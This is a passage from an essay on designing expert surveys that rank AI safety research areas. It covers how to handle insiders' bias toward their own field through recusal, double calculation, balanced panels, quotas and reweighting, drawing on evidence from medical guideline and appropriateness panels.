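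But an NIH committee without insiders can still read the full application and discuss it with other scientists. Survey respondents have only an area's name, a short description and what they already know. Excluding insiders could therefore do more harm in a survey, especially for an area that outsiders have barely heard of.

The effect of dropping insiders also depends on the number of raters. In the invented error calculation from the previous section, dropping the insiders from a panel of four insiders and four outsiders raises the error from 0.19 to 0.36. With 20 of each, the error rises only from about 0.06 to 0.07.

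Recusal may also have benefits that the 2% to 3% figure leaves out. Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club may discourage newcomers, such as students from minority groups or rural institutions. That harm would not show up in the citations of existing researchers.

### When published views count as a conflict

The panels of specialists who write treatment guidelines for doctors have tested recusal for intellectual commitments most directly. *The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) proposed a way to manage these panels' conflicts. The American College of Chest Physicians adopted the approach for the ninth edition of its guidelines on antithrombotic treatment, which prevents and treats blood clots.

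According to Ignacio Neumann, who studied the policy for a doctoral thesis, the college gave intellectual conflicts the same emphasis as financial ones. A panelist had an intellectual conflict if their academic work, such as a trial or a grant, bore directly on a recommendation and could attach them to a particular view. A methodologist with no conflicts, trained in weighing research evidence, led each chapter. Specialists with a conflict could help gather and interpret the evidence but could not vote on the recommendation or join the discussion that decided it.

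Because the college tied conflicts to single recommendations, most specialists kept most of their votes. *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important* (Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues) analyzed disclosures by 102 panelists about 431 recommendations. The median panelist had no intellectual conflict serious enough to bar them from voting, though one had 32. Thirty-seven panelists had a serious intellectual conflict but no serious financial one on at least one recommendation. A purely financial rule would have missed these conflicts, which affected 63 recommendations.

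### How the panel followed its own rules

Most of the panelists interviewed said the chapter panels applied the restrictions loosely. One methodologist admitted letting everyone keep commenting on every topic. Panelists settled nearly all of the 628 recommendations by discussion within their chapters. They voted on nine disputed questions at a final conference, using an anonymous electronic system.

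Neumann and colleagues later surveyed all 67 people who attended and searched their publications for undeclared ties. They found panelists with conflicts on eight of the nine questions, and on seven of these, only 5% to 33% of those with a conflict said they had abstained because of it. On the remaining question, all 14 abstained, but those conflicts were known only because the panelists had declared them. Nearly all the conflicts found in publications were financial, so the study shows mainly that an honor system works badly when votes are secret. It provides little evidence about whether people with intellectual conflicts are especially unwilling to abstain.

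The researchers then checked whether the improper votes could have changed the results. They assumed that everyone who voted despite a conflict had sided with the majority. Without those votes, the majority would still have held on six of the eight questions. On a question about preventing clots after orthopedic surgery, one type of blood thinner beat a compression device combined with aspirin by nine votes, and 18 panelists with conflicts had voted. Half of the 18 had ties to makers of both drugs, so nobody can tell which option their interests favored.

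Strong recommendations, which apply to nearly all patients, fell from 64% in the previous edition to 33%. Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology* that conflict management and methodology together heavily influenced the strength of recommendations. Recusal from voting probably explains little of the fall, since the panel voted on only nine recommendations. The methodologists had more influence, and the panel graded evidence more strictly. Neumann and colleagues likewise suspect that the methodologists' leadership mattered more than the exclusions.

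### What the panelists thought

The methodologists liked the policy. Of the ten leading specialists, six had a more favorable view of it after taking part and four remained skeptical. One called the idea of an intellectual conflict of interest "just crap", and another complained that it made a scientist's contributions look like an evil influence. Some specialists felt so cut off that they never fully engaged with the work. In two of the 14 chapters, the methodologist and the specialist clashed, and those involved were unwilling to work on later editions.

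The specialists also pointed out that methodologists have intellectual commitments, for example to their preferred system for grading evidence. Neumann and two of the other researchers acknowledged having this interest themselves. But even the unhappy specialists valued having someone without a conflict on each chapter. A survey of AI safety priorities could copy this by putting someone who works in none of the ranked areas in charge of the list, the wording and deciding who counts as an insider.

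Recusal for intellectual conflicts remained uncommon in later guidelines. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) examined 39 heart and lung guidelines from 2018 and 2019. It counted an author as having a conflict if they had written a study the panel reviewed, an editorial about one of the recommendations, or an earlier guideline on the subject. By this definition, 473 of the 737 authors (64%) had a conflict. None of the guidelines reported a recusal for that reason, although 18 came from organizations whose policies covered intellectual conflicts.

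In the typical guideline, 20% of the authors had published an editorial that agreed with a recommendation, and none had published one that disagreed. These authors may have steered the panel toward their own views, or the evidence may have supported those views. Brems and colleagues say that nobody knows how much intellectual conflicts of interest bias recommendations. But such conflicts can damage trust even when they cause no bias. They were a large part of why the main professional society of American family doctors refused to endorse a 2017 guideline on high blood pressure.

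Some panels restrict votes. For the *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines* on preventing clots in injured patients, panelists who had led directly relevant research could not vote on the matching recommendations. Japanese guideline developers did something similar for the *Clinical Practice Guideline for Rehabilitation Nutrition 2026* (2026). By contrast, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council accepts in *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest* that intellectual interests carry a risk of bias, but does not treat them as genuine conflicts.

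### Recusal in an AI safety survey

Surveyors can enforce recusal more easily than a guideline panel can, because they calculate the averages and can leave out insiders' ratings without relying on anyone to abstain. But this can leave too few ratings. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only the categories in which they claimed expertise, so leaving out insiders would delete nearly all of their 546 assessments. The narrower definition that the chest physicians used would still remove many, since the surveyors mainly invited people who had published in each area.

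The severity ratings by Saeri and colleagues have the same problem, but their question about the most concerning risks does not, because every expert chose from all 24. If experts sat out their own areas, 109 of the 272 could still vote on AI's lack of transparency and 188 on weapons and cyberattacks. The surveyors would have to report the percentage of eligible experts who chose each risk, since a plain count would put risks with many specialists at a disadvantage. And because the experts claimed expertise in so many areas, a typical expert would be unable to vote on about a third of the list.

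Even if everyone rates everything, the surveyor has to decide which area is each respondent's own. Someone who uses interpretability tools to catch a model sabotaging its work works in both interpretability and control. A specialist recused from one of the 2025 list's two nearly identical cyber areas could still rate the other. Respondents who choose their own labels may leave out the area they most want to support. The chest physicians' panelists often failed to declare all their ties.

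Akl and colleagues' distinction between primary and secondary conflicts suggests a compromise. Respondents could sit out the area that takes up most of their time and still rate any others they work in. This would remove the rating where self-interest is strongest, but someone who spends a third of their time on AI control could still favor it.

Recusal can also distort a ranking, because each area then has a different group of raters. In the earlier example, interpretability and evaluations had equal merit, and both averaged 4.15 when equal numbers from the two groups rated them. With recusal, evaluation researchers give interpretability 3.8 and interpretability researchers give evaluations 4.0, so evaluations lead only because interpretability researchers rate everything more generously. A surveyor can correct for generosity with the rating model, but not if those are the only two areas,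 because the two groups would no longer rate anything in common.

### Calculating the ranking twice

An easier option is to have everyone rate every area, record where each person works, and calculate the ranking with and without own-area ratings. This applies the chest physicians' check on improper votes to a list of research areas. The table illustrates this with invented importance scores. It assumes that 20 people rate five areas, each person works in exactly one of them, and the groups are equally generous.

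| Area | Number of insiders | Insiders' average | Average of all 20 ratings | Average without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 5 | 4.40 | 4.25 (1st) | 4.20 (1st) |
| Interpretability | 8 | 4.50 | 4.10 (2nd) | 3.83 (4th) |
| AI control | 2 | 4.50 | 4.05 (3rd) | 4.00 (2nd) |
| Model security | 1 | 5.00 | 3.95 (4th) | 3.89 (3rd) |
| Scalable oversight | 4 | 4.00 | 3.65 (5th) | 3.56 (5th) |

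Evaluations come first and scalable oversight last in both versions, so insiders' ratings of their own areas don't affect those positions. Interpretability falls from second to fourth. A funder supporting the top three areas would include interpretability in one version and model security in the other.

Leaving out specialists' ratings of their own field changes the average more for fields with many specialists, even if those specialists are no more partial. Interpretability's average falls by 0.27, because its specialists are 40% of the raters and rated it 0.67 points higher than the others did. The only security specialist rated security more than a point higher than the others did, but leaving out that one rating of 20 lowers the average by just 0.06.

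The two versions don't show who is right about interpretability, but a funder that compares them could ask its eight specialists for the evidence behind their ratings before deciding between interpretability and security.

When the boundaries between areas are disputed, a surveyor can do the second calculation two ways, once without each person's ratings of their main area and once without their ratings of any area they have worked in. If an area's rank is the same in every version, it does not depend on where the surveyor draws the boundaries. For a promise score, the surveyor could also leave out only the insiders' importance ratings and keep their tractability ratings.

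Some movement is also due to chance, because dropping any eight of 20 ratings would change an average. If ratings typically differ from an area's average by one point, the average would shift by 0.27 or more in either direction about one time in seven, even if insiders and outsiders agreed. The surveyor can check this by repeatedly dropping eight ratings at random and counting how often interpretability's average moves at least as far.

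## Does balancing the mix of respondents fix the ranking?

A surveyor can keep experts' ratings of their own area, which recusal removes, and instead balance the panel so that each area has an equal share of the respondents. This works well if insiders in every area overrate their own area by about the same amount. Medical researchers have given the same questions to panels with different mixes of respondents, and their results suggest that the amount varies a good deal.

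### How a large field rises in a ranking

Suppose everyone rates every area, all respondents are equally generous, and outsiders are right on average. The earlier formula for an area's mean rating then simplifies to

area's average = merit + own-field gap × insiders' share of the raters

The table applies this to three areas with a gap of 0.6 each.

| Area | True merit | Share of respondents | Average with these shares | Average with equal shares |
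|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.5 | 60% | 3.86 | 3.70 |
| Capability evaluations | 3.6 | 30% | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| AI control | 3.7 | 10% | 3.76 | 3.90 |

The survey reverses the true order, even though interpretability researchers favor their own area no more than control researchers do. Interpretability gains 0.36 points because its own researchers make up 60% of the panel, while control gains 0.06. If each area had an equal share of the panel, every area would gain 0.2 points and the ranking would match the true order.

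Two areas swap places when the gap multiplied by the difference in their shares exceeds the difference in their merits. Interpretability overtakes control once the gap passes 0.4, because their shares differ by 50 percentage points and their merits by 0.2. Evaluations overtake control only once the gap passes 0.5. The areas most likely to swap are therefore a very large one and a very small one with similar merits.

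Balancing also works if the insiders are right. Suppose outsiders underrate every area by 0.6, so that the true merits are 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. The 60/30/10 panel still puts interpretability first, because too few of its respondents know control's value, while equal shares still give the correct order. Unlike the best expertise weight, equal shares work whichever group is wrong, as long as insiders' and outsiders' ratings differ by the same amount in every area.

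### When the gap differs between areas

Now suppose the gap is 1.2 for interpretability, 0.6 for evaluations and zero for control. The average gap is still 0.6, but a perfectly balanced panel now gives scores of 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7, which reverses the true order. With smaller differences between the gaps (0.9, 0.6 and 0.3), all three areas tie at 3.8.

A longer list of areas reduces this error. If each of three areas supplies a third of the respondents, a difference of 1.2 between two gaps shifts the comparison by 0.4 points. With 20 areas, each supplies a twentieth, and the shift is 0.06 points.

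This protection disappears if respondents rate only their own areas, as in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, because any difference between the gaps then affects the ranking in full.

### What differently composed medical panels decided

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have asked panels of about nine doctors when a procedure is worth doing. Panelists rate a long list of "indications" (types of patient and condition) from 1 to 9, where higher means more appropriate. In several studies, two panels of different make-up rated the same procedure.

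*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two RAND panels on spinal manipulation for low-back pain, one made up only of chiropractors and the other of chiropractors and medical doctors. In 1992, Leape and colleagues compared an all-surgical panel with a mixed one on carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. Scott and Black did the same for gallbladder removal in 1991.

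| Procedure | Rated appropriate: specialist panel | Rated appropriate: mixed panel | Rated inappropriate: specialist panel | Rated inappropriate: mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal manipulation | 33% | 9% | 45% | 54% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 24% | 14% | 61% | 70% |
| Gallbladder removal | 29% | 13% | 27% | 50% |

The specialists rated more indications appropriate every time. But the chiropractors still rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate. They judged 1,570 in all, according to Shekelle, Adams and colleagues (1992) in *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain*.

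These comparisons understate the gap between insiders and outsiders because the mixed panels could include insiders. Coulter's mixed panel, for instance, included chiropractors.

Some of the differences between panels could come from the particular people chosen. In a comparison Chassin reported in 1989, two similar panels of physicians rated coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, four years apart. They put 82 of 96 groups of indications in the same category, and neither panel called anything appropriate that the other called inappropriate. For medical indications, then, the mix of specialties seems to matter more than the choice of individuals.

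Rankings of broad topics may be less stable. In 1995 Brown and Redman asked two groups of 27 doctors, each from a range of specialties, to choose priorities for promoting women's health. The groups selected similar issues, but "healthy weight" came first in one with 22% of the votes and near the bottom in the other with 5%. Choosing health priorities is more like ranking AI safety areas than rating surgical indications is, so even a balanced survey could produce a different order with different people.

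### How large the gap is between doctors who perform a procedure and those who don't

In 1996 Kahan and colleagues analyzed panels that rated six procedures, comparing doctors who perform each procedure with specialists in related diseases and primary care doctors. On a nine-point scale, those who perform a procedure rated it about one point higher on average than primary care doctors did, and the related specialists fell in between. A one-point gap on that scale is equivalent to half a point on a five-point scale, close to the 0.6 in the example. But the gap varied widely between procedures.

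| Procedure | Rated appropriate by doctors who perform it | Rated appropriate by primary care doctors | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography | 58% | 23% | 35 |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 34% | 14% | 20 |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47% | 31% | 16 |
| Cataract surgery | 53% | 40% | 13 |
| Surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm | 38% | 29% | 9 |
| Coronary angioplasty | 36% | 27% | 9 |

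If AI safety areas varied this much, equal shares of respondents would not reliably produce the right order, at least for a short list. Angioplasty, which opens a blocked heart artery from inside, was also unusual because the related specialists, who included surgeons, rated it appropriate for more indications (42%) than the cardiologists who perform it did.

Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, compared the ratings of surgeons and other physicians on a single panel after it had finished. The three vascular surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, at an average of 5.1 across 782 indications. The six other physicians gave it an average of 4.5. The whole panel therefore averaged about 4.7, while a panel of surgeons alone would have averaged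 5.1.

The surgeons also agreed more with the recommendations of the vascular surgeons' societies. Herrin and colleagues conclude that disagreement within the panel explains why its ratings differed so much from the societies' advice. A funder could see a similar gap if a workshop of control researchers and a mixed panel both published priorities for control.

The gap was larger for necessity, a stricter standard than appropriateness. The surgeons averaged 6.8 and the others 5.8 on the 221 indications that the panel rated for necessity. So the wording of a survey question can change how much the mix of respondents matters.

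Insiders on medical panels gave more favorable ratings, unlike the medical school's harsh grant reviewers, even though the panels judge very specific cases, which give insiders plenty of faults to notice. This may be because surgeons judging an operation are assessing something they do themselves, whereas grant reviewers assess someone else's plan. Many doctors also earn money from the procedures they rate, a more direct incentive than most AI safety researchers have. None of these studies checked the ratings against patients' results, so the doctors who perform a procedure may have overrated it or may have known its benefits better.

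### When a group favors some items and not others

One group can also rate some items on a list higher than another group does, and other items lower. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) asked 346 general practitioners and mental health professionals in England to rate four treatments for three conditions, including chronic fatigue syndrome, again on a scale from 1 to 9.

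For chronic fatigue, the mental health professionals initially rated cognitive behavioral therapy about 1.2 points higher than the general practitioners did, and behavioral therapy about 0.6 points higher. They rated antidepressants and brief psychodynamic therapy, a different kind of talking treatment, about 0.3 points lower. The researchers had recruited some of them through an association of behavioral and cognitive psychotherapists, so these respondents were rating their own method. Their lower ratings for psychodynamic therapy may reflect disagreement between schools of therapy.

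Suppose a surveyor added an equal number of mental health professionals to a panel of general practitioners. Cognitive behavioral therapy would gain about 0.6 points and antidepressants would lose about 0.15, shifting the difference between them by about 0.75. The choice of an equal mix would partly decide which treatment ranked higher, even though the mix looks fair. An AI safety survey would have the same problem if interpretability researchers favored control and disliked evaluations.

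Specialty is still the sensible trait to balance first. Carpenter and colleagues found smaller differences by age and sex than by profession. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared participants within panels and 30 that compared panels. Specialty was the only characteristic with much general evidence behind it. Hutchings and Raine recommend mixed panels because they can consider a wider range of opinions.

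Hutchings and Raine also found that people whose work would be judged using a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. So outsiders can have interests too. A researcher at an AI company that would have to pass dangerous-capability tests might rate research on such tests lower. Adding more company researchers to a survey would not make it more neutral.

A panel balanced by specialty can still be unbalanced in other ways. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) surveyed practicing physicians about coronary angiography after a heart attack. The physicians agreed with a panel of clinical experts on most indications, which suggests that a well-designed panel can represent a whole profession. But physicians in New York, and those who worked for health maintenance organizations (insurers that also provide the care), rated the procedure less appropriate than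 other physicians did. Someone surveying AI safety researchers would probably want a mix of employers within each research area as well as a mix of areas.

A panel that begins balanced will end up leaning toward insiders if outsiders give way more readily after seeing the other panelists' ratings. Kahan and colleagues measured how far doctors' second-round ratings moved toward the panel's first-round median. For angioplasty, primary care doctors moved 0.76 points and the doctors who perform it moved 0.33. For carotid endarterectomy, they moved 0.49 and 0.18. A single round of private ratings avoids this problem.

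### Recruiting to quotas

A surveyor who uses quotas decides in advance how many respondents to recruit from each area and keeps inviting people until each quota is full. Every respondent then counts equally, and small areas get enough raters for meaningful averages.

Quotas work best when there are many people to invite. Carpenter and colleagues invited 2,680 general practitioners and 310 mental health professionals to their face-to-face groups, and reserved places for each profession in the mixed ones. Only 5.8% of the general practitioners took part in the first round, compared with 15.5% of the mental health professionals, so it took about 17 invitations to fill each general practitioner's place and six or seven to fill each mental health professional's. The researchers could draw on a database of 27,723 general practitioners, but a surveyor who needs ten AI control researchers has no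 pool of that size.

The researchers also filled each group with the first 14 people to respond. This ensures the right number from each profession, but it selects the people keenest to answer, who in a small research area are quite likely to be its strongest advocates.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to balance the invitations but did not set quotas. They first contacted 470 researchers on December 21, 2024, and sent three reminders in January. Some categories had few responses, so they invited 45 more experts for those categories on February 22, 2025, and reminded them on March 3. The last responses came in on March 4, which gave the extra experts ten days to answer, compared with ten weeks for the first group.

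Even with more time, 45 invitations would have changed little. At the survey's overall response rate of 10.6%, they would have produced about five respondents. If each rated two categories, they would have added only about ten sets of ratings across all the categories that had few. One area, on finding hidden capabilities in models, ended up with 16 raters. The ranking lost five entire categories, four of the seven areas in the category on how models learn and reason, and the area on evaluating whether AI can automate AI research.

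Getting ten raters for each of the 20 categories would take about 100 respondents, again at two categories each, and therefore about 940 invitations at that response rate. The field may not have that many suitable people outside the largest areas. Raising the response rate would help more, since at 30% about 330 invitations would be enough. O'Brien and colleagues suggest paying respondents next time, which could also bring in people who care less about promoting their area.

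### Reweighting the answers afterward

Reweighting takes the responses a survey received and adjusts how much each group of specialists counts. The simplest way is to average the ratings within each group, then average the group averages, so that every group has the same influence regardless of its size. This requires no new data if the survey recorded everyone's specialty and everyone rated the same areas.

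Weighting the groups equally can let a few people decide the result. Suppose 40 people respond: 24 interpretability researchers, 14 evaluation researchers and two control researchers. Each control researcher then has a sixth of the total weight and each interpretability researcher has a seventy-second, so one control researcher counts as much as 12 interpretability researchers. If one control researcher lowers an area's rating by one point, the area's average falls by 0.17, which is more than the difference in merit between neighboring areas in the example. Without weights it would fall by 0.025.

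The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights), where the weights add up to 1

Here the sum of squared weights is 24 × (1/72)² + 14 × (1/42)² + 2 × (1/6)², or about 0.068, so the 40 answers give about as much precision as 15 equally weighted ones. If ratings of an area typically differ from its average by one point, the standard error grows from 0.16 to 0.26. Reweighting also can't make the two people in the smallest group more typical of their field. If they are more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues, reweighting gives their enthusiasm more influence on the average.

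Capping the weights makes the result steadier but corrects less of the imbalance among respondents. If no one may count more than four times as much as an interpretability researcher, the effective sample size rises to about 32, and the groups' shares become 43%, 43% and 14%. With a gap of 0.6, evaluations then scores 3.86, control 3.79 and interpretability 3.76. Without weights, control would come last.

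The surveyor could also fix the insiders' share of the weight in each area's score, for instance at a fifth. The two control researchers would then carry a tenth of the weight each in control's score and count as ordinary outsiders for every other area. In the example, the areas would score 3.62, 3.72 and 3.82, in the right order, and control's score would be as precise as one from 27 equally weighted answers. The surveyor has to adjust for each person's generosity first, because the weights on the groups differ from area to area.

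The fixed share doesn't have to be a fifth. With a smaller share, any difference between the gaps affects the ranking less, and a share of zero is the same as recusal. In practice, a surveyor can combine the two methods by recruiting at least five or six people from each area and then using modest weights to correct the remaining imbalance.

### Who decides what counts as a field

If each specialty gets an equal share of respondents, the mix depends on how the subject is divided. The list used by O'Brien and colleagues has two categories for evaluations (the science of evaluation and tests for particular dangers), two for security, and one for interpretability. If each category supplied a twentieth of the respondents, evaluation specialists would make up a tenth of the panel and interpretability specialists a twentieth. Someone who wanted more influence for their own area could argue for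 splitting it into more categories.

Areas missing from the list have no insiders to balance. Respondents to the 2025 survey suggested 16 research directions that it had left out.

A surveyor has to choose how to divide the field into areas, but can show how much the choice matters. Fixing the list of areas before anyone responds prevents people from redrawing it to suit the results. The surveyor can then calculate the ranking once with broad areas, such as all evaluation work together, and again with narrow ones. A funder can rely more on the ranks of areas that keep their place in both. Fixing the insiders' share for each area also makes splitting an area less rewarding, because splitting then gives its specialists no additional weight when others' areas are scored.

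### Whether small fields deserve an equal voice

Giving each specialty equal weight can look unfair to researchers. If 1,000 people work on interpretability and 20 on control, each control researcher's opinion counts 50 times as much as an interpretability researcher's. A single laboratory might employ most of the 20 control researchers and could effectively set their field's position.

The survey is meant to estimate which research would reduce harm the most, so the objection has less force than it would in an election. A thousand interpretability researchers who share the same bias provide much less information than a thousand independent estimates would. The worry about a single laboratory is more serious. Limiting the number of respondents from each employer would help, though it might leave almost nobody in a very small area.

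A field may also be small because experts judged it unpromising. Its size would then be evidence about its merit, and giving fields equal shares would discard that evidence and give extra influence to the few who stayed. Those who stayed are also likely to be the most convinced, so their gap could be larger than in other fields, which is a problem for balancing.

However, researchers who considered a field and rejected it can give it low ratings as outsiders, which brings down its average. Counting the field's size as well would use their judgment twice. Size also reflects things other than merit, such as how long the field has existed, how much funding it has received and whether researchers can get access to the models they need.

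The surveyor could ask people who used to work in a small field to rate it and explain why they left. They know the work firsthand and no longer depend on its funding, although some may be justifying their decision to leave. If most of them left because the methods failed, a funder has reason to distrust the remaining researchers' high ratings. If they left because the grants ran out, the field's small size is weak evidence about its promise.
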